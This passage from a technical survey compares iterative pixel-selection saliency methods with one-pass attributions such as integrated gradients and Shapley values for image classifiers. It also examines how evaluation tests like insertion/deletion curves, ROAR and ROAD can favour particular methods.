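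As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected for the predicted class instead of the true one. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that if a method explains the true class, a subset can predict the label better than the full image does, even for an ideal predictor. It also proves that this can't happen on average if the choice depends only on the image, as it does with the predicted class. But for some images, the subset can still make the predicted class look more likely than the full image does, because the method may leave out evidence against that class.

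In the linear example from the section on Greedy PIG, f = 0.5·m₁ + 0.2·m₂ − 0.3·m₃ + 0.1·m₄, the full image has a confidence of 0.5, and removing pixel 3 raises it to 0.8. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, dropping the word "denies" from "denies chest pain" could raise a patient's predicted chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

The top-5 figures on ImageNet fit this account. For new Inception v3 networks, top-5 accuracy was 21 points higher than top-1 accuracy with random pixels, but only 12 points higher with selected ones. Selecting pixels for a single class seems to discard evidence for the other likely classes, so the true class was harder to recover when the original network was wrong.

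### What retraining and transfer can settle

Retraining shows that the subsets contain information about the class, but not whether the original network used it. On ResNet50's selected pixels, the original network reached 45.14% accuracy and a new network trained on them reached 65.71%, so the images held information that the original network could not use in that form.

If the mask encodes the class, networks with other architectures could learn that code too, because they also trained on the selected subsets. Transfer to these networks is still some evidence that the result doesn't depend on quirks of the first architecture, since a second is unlikely to share them.

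| Subsets from | That network's accuracy on them | New network | New network's accuracy on them | Same architecture on full images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | ResNet20 | 94.88% | 92.52% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | VGG16 | 94.88% | 93.69% |
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | ResNet18 | 92.53% | 95.17% |
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | VGG16 | 92.47% | 93.69% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | ResNet20 | 92.05% | 92.52% |
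| VGG16 | 93.27% | ResNet18 | 92.57% | 95.17% |

The new network's accuracy tracks that of the network that chose the pixels. ResNet20 does better with 5% of the pixels than with whole images, provided that ResNet18 picks them. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with blur, noise and other corruptions, ResNet20 rises from 69.44% on full images to 75.14% on ResNet18's subsets, where ResNet18 itself reaches 75.15%. This doesn't contradict the proof by Jethani and colleagues, because the proof concerns ideal predictors and ResNet20 isn't one.

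The natural explanation is that the choice of pixels makes the selecting network's prediction easy to infer, and the new networks mostly recover that prediction. If so, they should also repeat its mistakes. Comparing the errors image by image would test this, but Carter and colleagues report only overall accuracies.

Testing the subsets on a second network without retraining it avoids the problem, because that network has had no chance to learn a code. A ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. A ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. These scores are well above 10%, so the subsets contain some evidence that several networks share, but most of what made them sufficient was specific to one set of weights.

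Carter and colleagues take this to mean that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that predict the class, and that each network learns its own. A search that exploits one network's errors on unnatural images would also produce this result, and some further evidence favours this second explanation. New ResNet18 networks trained on selected subsets reached 20.9% accuracy on full images, against 26.1% for those trained on random subsets. The gap was larger for ResNet20 (21.0% against 38.7%). For VGG16, selected subsets gave higher accuracy (41.6% against 25.7%), but when the training images had the usual random crops and flips, random subsets did better for all three networks. Carter and colleagues caution that full images are unlike the training data. That is true for both kinds of subset, so it doesn't alone explain why networks trained on selected pixels usually did worse on full images.

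A better test would use a network that can't learn the code. Jethani and colleagues train one network on randomly masked images and use it to evaluate every method. Random masks carry no information about the class, so this network learns how probable each class is given only the visible values. In the red-and-blue example, it would correctly rate cat and dog as equally likely. Carter and colleagues already had networks trained on random 5% subsets but don't report how those networks perform on the selected subsets. High accuracy on the selected subsets would support their conclusion much better than retraining does. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the selected masks may be very unlike the random ones used in training.

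The experiments establish that networks trained in the usual way give confident answers to inputs that people can't recognise. Showing that a few pixels are sufficient for a confident answer doesn't establish whether those pixels drive the decision on the full image.

### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tested two remedies and judged both by the size of the sufficient subsets. They reason that people classify images more accurately when more pixels remain, so a network that needs larger subsets probably relies on more meaningful content.

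An ensemble averages the raw scores of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.07% accuracy, compared with 95.17% for one network, and its subsets were larger than those of the individual members. Larger subsets are expected if subsets rarely transfer between networks, because a subset has to work for the networks' combined score. Averaging also weakens the errors that a search can exploit. If five networks have independent errors of equal size, the standard deviation of their average error is about 45% of a single network's.

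Input dropout sets each pixel to zero with a probability of 20%, both in training and in use. This also made the subsets larger. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.17% to 94.15% on ordinary test images but rose from 75.08% to 80.35% on the corrupted ones. The subsets may have grown partly because the network randomly drops about a fifth of the visible pixels each time it runs, so a subset needs spare pixels to reach the threshold reliably.

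Subset size is a questionable measure, however. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. This leaves the order of the classes unchanged, but it raised ResNet18's average subset from 2.53% to 3.54% of the image, partly because fewer images then reached 99% confidence. Larger subsets can therefore reflect lower confidence instead of better evidence. Carter and colleagues decline to compare subset sizes between architectures for this reason, and the same caution should apply when using subset size to judge their remedies.

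They also found that, within each network, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold, even though the network was less confident about them, which would normally make the subsets larger. This suggests that a very small subset could be a sign of a possible error, whatever its pixels mean. A network given adversarial training, which teaches it to resist small malicious changes, still classified meaningless subsets with high confidence.

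### Training a network to tolerate gaps

If a network trains on images with gaps, masked images resemble its training data. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions then changed much less as patches were removed. They also tested LIME maps by removing the top-ranked patches and counting changed predictions. The original ResNet's maps did no better than random ones, but the retrained network's maps did clearly better than random.

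Brocki and Chung mask single pixels as well as squares in training images, altering each batch with 50% probability. In an altered batch, they set a random share of the pixels to zero, up to 30% for ImageNet, along with randomly placed squares up to 10 pixels wide. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101 (photographs of dishes) and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10.

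Brocki and Chung's most relevant result for backward elimination comes from removing pixels with negative scores first. These pixels should count against the predicted class, so removing them should raise its raw score. The score fell immediately in ordinary networks, but in networks trained on images with gaps it rose at first, as expected. Brocki and Chung suspect that masking errors hid the effect in ordinary networks. Batched Gradient SIS also removes such pixels first, so its early predictions in an ordinary network may be wrong for the same reason.

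Neither training scheme comes close to the conditions of a late round, where 90% or 95% of the pixels are missing. A wider range of random masks would help, but there are far too many possible subsets for a network to learn them all. A search will still tend towards the ones the network handles badly.

Training on images with random gaps also doesn't teach a network to ignore the shape of a mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated their broken-mask test on a ResNet-50 whose training had included grey patches. It handled grey filling much better overall, but for sunglasses and megaliths it still seemed to use the mask's outline.

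Training with gaps also produces a new network, which may rely on different pixels from a classifier already in use. A map of the new network may therefore not explain the original classifier. Developers can avoid this problem only by training the classifier with gaps from the start and accepting the small loss of accuracy.

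## Comparing iterative maps with one-pass maps

Even if a classifier handled masked images perfectly, an iterative map and a one-pass map of the same decision could disagree, because they measure different things. Integrated gradients divide credit among all the pixels that carry evidence, while an iterative search looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the decision. Most published tests favor one kind of map, so a map can score higher without being more accurate.

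### Shared credit and greedy order

The best-known rule for dividing credit is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team. Suppose we add the pixels to the baseline image one at a time, in random order, and record how much the confidence rises when pixel i enters. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/p!) · Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

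where the sum runs over the p! orders and S contains the pixels that come before i.

The four-pixel example uses f = 0.7·max(m₁, m₂) + 0.2·m₃ + 0.1·m₄. Pixel 1 comes before pixel 2 in half of the 24 orders in which the pixels can be added, and it adds 0.7 each time. In the other half it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.35. Pixel 2 also gets 0.35, and pixels 3 and 4 get 0.2 and 0.1. Integrated gradients gave the same scores.

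A greedy search follows only one of the 24 orders. Here that order is 1, 3, 4, 2, and the rises are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. They add up to 1.0, as they do along any order, so completeness doesn't distinguish the two kinds of map. But the greedy order loses symmetry, because it puts pixel 1 first and pixel 2 last even though they are interchangeable.

The difference matters when a map is meant to reveal that a classifier relies on bad evidence. Suppose a medical classifier can recognise a disease from either the lesion or a hospital's watermark alone. A greedy search that picks the lesion first will rank the watermark near the bottom, and a user could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores it. A map that shared credit between the two would highlight both.

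*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating* (2023) separates two qualities of a map. Soundness is the degree to which the highlighted features are predictive, and completeness is how well the map reveals all the predictive features. (Completeness means something different for integrated gradients, where it concerns the sum of the scores.) In the four-pixel example, the subset {1, 3} is sound but incomplete.

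The difference is visible in photographs with several objects of the same class. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) compared a gradient-based method called DAVE with SEAMS, their own method for finding a small sufficient mask, in *What Pixels Are Enough?* In pictures such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors, DAVE highlighted all the objects, while SEAMS concentrated on one or a few.

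Sharing credit can also hide evidence completely. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) give the function (x₁ − x₂)² at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients assign 0 to both features, and so does the Shapley value, because each feature raises the output when added first and lowers it by the same amount when added second. The scores correctly sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which is 0, but setting either feature alone to zero would change the output from 0 to 1.

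### When a method optimises its own test

Insertion and deletion curves are convenient because they require only the model and no human annotation. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, note that these curves commonly serve as the decisive tests for new attribution methods.

Such a test is partly circular for an iterative method. Exact forward selection picks each pixel to make the next point on the insertion curve as high as possible, and exact backward elimination does the same from the other end of the ranking. Greedy PIG approximates this objective with gradients, and PhaseWin's objective includes it. Their high insertion scores are therefore mainly evidence that the search worked.

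The circularity is harmless if the user wants a short sufficient list, because that is what the insertion curve measures. It becomes a problem when someone cites a high score as evidence for a broader claim, such as that the map shows how the classifier uses the whole image. According to Cai and colleagues, Wang and Wang optimised the test score directly and obtained removal orders that maximise the change in the prediction but no longer reflect the model's behaviour, as an explanation should.

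An iterative search also benefits from the classifier's errors on unnatural images, and a test that uses the same baseline counts those errors as success. Using different baselines for the search and the test removes part of this advantage. Testing on a second network would remove more, but it would also lower the score of a map that correctly shows behaviour specific to the first network.

### Tests with a different target

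Tests that don't reward the search's objective have other biases. One example is the in-domain single deletion score, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth use in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They train the model on images with one patch deleted, so that such images are in its training distribution. They then delete each patch separately and compute the rank correlation between the drops in output and the attribution scores.

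This avoids heavily masked images and leakage of the class through the mask. But it treats the effects of single removals as ground truth, and single removals can't detect redundancy. We can see the consequence in the four-pixel example by scoring three pixel orders on insertion, deletion, and agreement with the single-removal drops of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Test | Occlusion: 3, 4, 1, 2 | Shared credit: 1, 2, 3, 4 | Greedy search: 1, 3, 4, 2 |
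|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.625 | 0.825 | 0.9 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| Rank correlation with single drops (higher is better) | 1.0 | −0.78 | 0.11 |

Of the three orders, the one from greedy search scores best on insertion because it avoids duplicates, and the one from shared credit scores best on deletion because it removes both copies early. The occlusion order scores best on single drops because occlusion directly computes how much the class score drops when one region is removed.

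*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) shows that sorting features by Shapley value, which shares credit among redundant features, need not give the optimal order for an insertion-deletion test. The order is optimal when the model is an increasing function of a sum of separate feature effects, as in logistic regression. Redundant pixels break this condition because their effects interact.

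Attribution maps can be tested on images made so that the correct answer is partly known. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes a test by Yang and Kim, who pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained a model to classify either the object or the background, so the tester knows where the relevant part is. A greedy map's result would depend on the scoring rule, though. A short sufficient list may lie entirely on the object but cover only a small part of it. It would then do well if the test measures the share of highlighted pixels that fall on the object, and badly if it measures how much of the object they cover.

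The grid pointing game is similar, because the tester knows which tile contains the class. Greedy PIG outperforms integrated gradients in that game, which modestly supports the claim that iterating improves more than just the score the method optimises.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in 2019 because masked images are unfamiliar to a network trained on intact ones. ROAR removes the pixels that a map ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the modified training images, and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. If the map is good, accuracy should drop substantially.

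ROAR is a poor fit for greedy maps. In the four-pixel example, removing the top two pixels in the greedy order leaves pixels 2 and 4, which still give a confidence of 0.8. Removing the top two by shared credit leaves a confidence of 0.3. A retrained network can learn to use the remaining duplicate, so ROAR penalises a ranking for placing duplicates low, which greedy search does by design. Gevaert and colleagues object more generally that ROAR measures which features are informative in the data. The retrained network can rely on parts of the image that the original network ignored.

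On three small datasets, Cai and colleagues reproduced Hooker and colleagues' puzzling finding that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all do worse than random removal when 90% of the features are removed. Part of the explanation is what they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest signed scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain, and these can still contain information about the class. For example, if the correct class and a rival both have a raw score of 0, a pixel that raises the correct class's score by 1 and the rival's by 3 lowers the confidence in the correct class from 50% to 12%. The pixel gets a negative attribution even though it is evidence for the class, and a retrained network can use it.

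Backward elimination also ranks such pixels lowest because it removes them first. Both problems could therefore worsen the ROAR results of iterative maps.

Cai and colleagues prefer instead to keep the top-ranked pixels. KEAR fully retrains the classifier on these pixels, while KAFT-C fine-tunes only its last layer, using 10% of the training images. When KAFT-C also uses 10% of the training epochs, it is about 100 times faster than KEAR. In all the small-scale tests, the keep-based versions ranked integrated gradients first, as Cai and colleagues expected from theory. This agreement is useful but not independent proof, since the expectation is itself about which method should rank first.

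Carter and colleagues trained classifiers on 5% pixel subsets, which was in effect a KEAR test of exact backward elimination. They compared the selected pixels with random ones, so the test doesn't show how much the rounds added, and information leaking through the mask inflates the result by an unknown amount. KAFT-C would make a comparison with one-pass maps practical even on ImageNet. At their speed of two to four seconds per image, Batched Gradient SIS could rank the pixels in 10% of the 1.28 million training images in three to six days. But the leak would remain, because fine-tuning can also train the last layer to use information from the mask.

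### Order of removal and filling

The early results of a removal test depend on the top of the pixel ranking if the most relevant pixels are removed first, and on the bottom if the least relevant are removed first. Rong and colleagues compared the two removal orders for eight one-pass methods on CIFAR-10, with and without retraining. The table gives rank correlations between the resulting rankings of methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

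| Comparison | Fixed fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retraining vs no retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining vs no retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed value, changing only the order of removal could reverse the ranking of attribution methods. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one smoothed with SmoothGrad ranked last when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but ranked first when those pixels were removed last.

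Rong and colleagues conclude that the noisy linear fill makes retraining unnecessary, and they call the test without retraining ROAD (RemOve And Debias). ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. Most of the time saved comes from skipping retraining, since the fixed fill without retraining took 18 seconds. The benefit of the noisy linear fill is that its results without retraining agree with the retrained results.

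The agreement does not extend far beyond that setting. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight one-pass methods in 26 combinations of dataset, network and removal order. Rankings were strongly correlated (above 0.8, by their definition) in only 2 of 18 comparisons when just the network changed, 5 of 18 when just the dataset changed, and none of nine when the removal order was reversed. The rankings were stable only between training checkpoints of the same network.

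They also tried ROAD on four of these combinations and found no strong correlations. This conflicts less with Rong and colleagues' result than it seems, because a correlation of 0.61 would count as only moderate on the same scale. ROAD reduces one source of disagreement, but results from different networks and datasets still aren't interchangeable.

How well a one-pass baseline ranks also depends on the benchmark. Gradient times input came first in Duan and colleagues' combined ranking, just ahead of integrated gradients. In Cai and colleagues' ImageNet test on ResNet50, it scored 13.0, against 21.5 for integrated gradients. On SwinT, a transformer, integrated gradients fell to 3.3, while a version averaged over noisy copies scored 30.1. Beating integrated gradients on a single network is therefore weak evidence that a method beats one-pass methods in general.

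The fill value alone can also determine which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 methods by deletion on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the order changed greatly with the fill. They prove that this happens even for a linear model. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal. Adding uniform noise instead changes the output by the weight times the noise, so plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal.

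Insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 fills, but this was because 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary images. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion mostly rewards methods that get the model out of this unnatural range in the fewest steps. Forward selection explicitly looks for pixels that do this, so its largest advantage may come from the least trustworthy part of the curve.

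### Step size, segments and score sizes

Singh and Namboodiri (2024), in *Saliency as a Schedule*, evaluated maps with 11 masks covering 0% to 100% of the image, so the first step on CIFAR-10 reveals about 102 pixels. Exact elimination found sufficient subsets of only 22 to 26 pixels on that dataset. A test with such coarse steps couldn't detect a better ordering of those pixels, which is where extra rounds should help most.

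The comparison also depends on when deletion stops. Gevaert and colleagues stop after deleting at most 15% of the pixels, to limit the effect of unnatural images, while Trędowicz and colleagues continue to 90%. When the most relevant pixels are deleted first, stopping early leaves the bottom of the ranking untested, including any duplicates that a greedy search put there.

IROF, which Rieger and Hansen introduced in 2020, removes segments of similar pixels instead of single pixels. It divides the image with a segmentation algorithm, averages the attribution scores in each segment, and removes the segments from the highest average down (or from the lowest up). Removing segments leaves fewer scattered gaps, but averaging can erase the information in a sparse pixel map. Suppose a map marks 100 pixels with 1 and the rest with 0, and the marked pixels are spread evenly over 50 segments of 1,000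 pixels each. Every segment averages 0.002, so the order of removal is arbitrary. A region search avoids this problem, especially if its regions match the segments used in the test.

For some one-pass methods, finer resolution also improves the deletion score but worsens the insertion score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduced HSIC-Attribution, varied the method's grid size on 1,000 ImageNet images. Finer grids improved the deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340. If an iterative method works on single pixels and a one-pass method works on a coarse grid, their scores can therefore differ because of resolution as well as the number of rounds.

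All of these curves use only the order of the scores. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes a test that also penalizes a map when the sizes of its scores don't match the model's response. This test could detect the distortion in Greedy PIG's recorded scores that the ordinary curves miss. It would not suit a pure rank map, whose scores have no meaningful sizes to compare.

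### Optimising the whole mask at once

A third approach selects the whole subset at once, without scoring pixels separately or removing them in rounds. It gives every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values by gradient descent. No value is final until the end, so an early mistake can in principle be corrected.

Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbations (2017) balanced the classifier's score against a penalty on mask size. The penalty's weight was hard to choose, since a weak penalty allows large, uninformative masks. Extremal perturbations (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) instead fix the area in advance and search for the smooth mask of that size that maximises the score. In the four-pixel example, an area of two pixels should give {1, 3} or {2, 3}, with a confidence of 0.9.

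A mask of this kind doesn't rank the pixels inside it. Running the search for several mask sizes doesn't necessarily produce a ranking either, because the best mask covering 5% of the image may not lie inside the best mask covering 10%.

Singh and Namboodiri solve this by optimising a ranking directly:

1. Give each pixel a score and smooth the scores, so that neighbouring pixels get similar values.
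2. Turn the scores into 20 nested masks of increasing area, from almost nothing to the whole image. Pixels with higher scores enter earlier.
3. Run the classifier on all the masked images. In insertion mode, the loss is minus the sum of the class scores. In deletion mode, it is the sum of the class scores with the masks reversed.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent and return to step 1.

These losses are close to the insertion and deletion areas. The experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 minimised both losses together and then tested the maps with insertion and deletion curves, so the evaluation was explicitly circular. However, the test filled removed pixels with noisy linear imputation instead of blur, and used hard masks instead of soft ones. The method came first in 15 of 18 measurements against four one-pass methods. With a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, the insertion area minus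 the deletion area was 0.615, compared with 0.469 for guided backpropagation and 0.370 for integrated gradients.

SEAMS goes back to a single mask but lets the search choose its size. It minimises

‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖² + λα,

where g is the output to preserve, x̃ is the partly replaced image, and α is a budget that limits how much of the original can stay visible. The output g can be the class probability or one of the network's internal representations. Trędowicz and colleagues fill the hidden parts with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The distorted copy is there to stop the search from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. The mask must also work when the combined image is randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured.

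The tests covered two transformers on ImageNet. The first two score columns below give the average class probability as pixels are removed, least relevant first, until 90% are gone. The last two give the class probability when only the most relevant 10% of pixels are kept and ROAD's fill replaces the rest. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Method | Curve, ViT-B/16 | Curve, DeiT-III-B/16 | Top 10%, ViT-B/16 | Top 10%, DeiT-III-B/16 |
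|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 62.1 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
| iGOS++ (mask optimisation) | 59.3 | 65.3 | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 56.5 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |

SEAMS leads throughout, but it optimises how well a small part of the image preserves the prediction, and both tests measure the same thing. The ranking of the other mask methods depends heavily on the test. For example, extremal perturbations beat integrated gradients on the curve but score more than 20 points lower on the top 10%.

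When Trędowicz and colleagues increased the number of optimisation steps from 50 to 500 on 100 images, the curve score rose from 64.9 to 68.3, but the top-10% score fell from 79.6 to 73.1. They explain that longer runs make the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels. After 2,000 steps on ViT-B/16, the budget for preserving a class probability averaged 1.5% of the image. A test that keeps 10% of the image would then mostly keep pixels that the mask hardly distinguishes.

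Optimising the pixels together doesn't guarantee that the search handles duplicates well. In the version of the example where ten copies carry the 0.7, the two other pixels are worth 0.2 and 0.1. If all the copies have equal mask values and share the gradient, each gets 0.07, so the search shifts its budget to the weaker pixels, as Greedy PIG does. A little noise can prevent this, because once one copy has a slightly higher mask value than the others, it receives the whole gradient of 0.7.

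Neither study includes a method that removes pixels in rounds. Singh and Namboodiri compare numerically with one-pass methods and include two mask methods only in the example pictures. Trędowicz and colleagues compare SEAMS with seven one-pass methods and two mask methods, although they cite sufficient input subsets as the origin of the idea. Their results therefore can't show whether joint optimisation finds better subsets than backward elimination or Greedy PIG.

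### Cost at equal numbers of calls

In the main comparison, SEAMS used 6,000 gradient calls per image and took 49 seconds. Extremal perturbations used the same number of calls, and iGOS++ used about 8% fewer. Integrated gradients took 1.2 seconds. The mask methods therefore used roughly equal amounts of computation, but the one-pass methods used less. The shortest SEAMS run used 600 calls, took about five seconds, and still beat the other methods on both kinds of test. For comparison, Batched Gradient SIS ranks a 299×299 image in 895 calls.

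Axiotis and colleagues gave Greedy PIG and integrated gradients the same number of calls, but integrated gradients needs far fewer, so most of its extra calls were probably wasted. Averaging over noisy copies of the image would use them better. In Cai and colleagues' test on ResNet50, this averaging raised the score of integrated gradients from 21.5 to 30.1. However, SmoothGrad, which averages in this way, still did far worse than Greedy PIG on the softmax curve.

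Following one random order from the baseline to the full image takes one classifier run per pixel. For a 224×224 image, one exact greedy ranking takes as many runs as about 25,000 random orders, which would give a sampled estimate of every pixel's Shapley value. With 49 regions, an exact greedy ranking takes only as many runs as 25 random orders, so the choice between a greedy ranking and Shapley values need not depend on computation.

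### Stability

A greedy order can change completely after a tiny change in the image. Suppose the redundant pair differs slightly in strength:

f = max(0.70·m₁, 0.69·m₂) + 0.2·m₃ + 0.1·m₄.

Exact greedy search ranks the pixels in the order 1, 3, 4, 2. If a slight change in the image swaps the strengths of pixels 1 and 2, the order becomes 2, 3, 4, 1. The rank correlation between the two maps is −0.8, although the top k pixels of each map give the same confidence for every k. The Shapley values of pixels 1 and 2 change only slightly, from 0.355 and 0.345 to 0.345 and 0.355.

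Integrated gradients are no more stable than greedy search here. Along the straight path, the slightly stronger pixel always determines the maximum, so it gets 0.70 and the other gets 0. The two pixels would share the score equally only if they were exactly tied. With the formula m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ instead of the maximum, a small difference in strength would barely change the pixels' scores. One-pass maps can therefore be unstable, even when they satisfy completeness.

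Random starts and random augmentations make optimised masks vary between runs. Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS with five seeds and compared the masks by correlation and by overlap, the shared area divided by the combined area. For a class probability on a small vision transformer, the average correlation was 0.84 and the overlap 0.62. Between that transformer and a convolutional network, they were 0.27 and 0.13. The choice of network affected the mask far more than the seed did, but two runs on the same network still disagreed on a noticeable share of the pixels. Randomising all of a network's parameters reduced the correlation with the original mask to 0.28 and the overlap to 0.04. This is evidence that SEAMS doesn't just trace edges in the image.

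Carter and colleagues' tie-breaking test on CIFAR-10 is the nearest equivalent for an iterative method. They didn't report correlation or overlap, so the size of the change can't be compared with the SEAMS results.

Trędowicz and colleagues also attacked each method's top 5% of pixels, changing their values slightly to try to make the classifier fail. On ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded in 85.2% of cases for SEAMS and 98.8% for integrated gradients. They interpret the lower rate as a sign that the evidence SEAMS selects is more stable. It could also mean that the classifier depends less on those pixels, since an attack on irrelevant pixels would rarely succeed. They also didn't recompute the map after changing the pixels, so the test doesn't measure the map's stability.

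### Readability

Masks from joint optimisation usually form connected shapes that are easier to recognise than the scattered pixels left by backward elimination. This is partly a result of how the methods are designed. Singh and Namboodiri smooth the scores at every step because they expect a sensible classifier to attend to connected areas, and region searches divide the image into connected pieces. Pixel-by-pixel elimination does not favour connected areas, so its maps can reveal that a classifier responds to isolated dots, but they can also be full of dots that are artefacts of the search.

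On retinal photographs from premature infants, SEAMS scored 65.9 on the deletion test and SmoothGrad scored 62.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trędowicz and colleagues argue that specialists should judge whether SEAMS highlights clinically meaningful structures in these photographs, because a deletion score can't establish that. Gevaert and colleagues caution, however, that a map that makes sense to people may still misrepresent the model. A clear picture of a blood vessel helps a doctor only if the classifier used the vessel, and smoothing can produce a clear picture whether or not it did.
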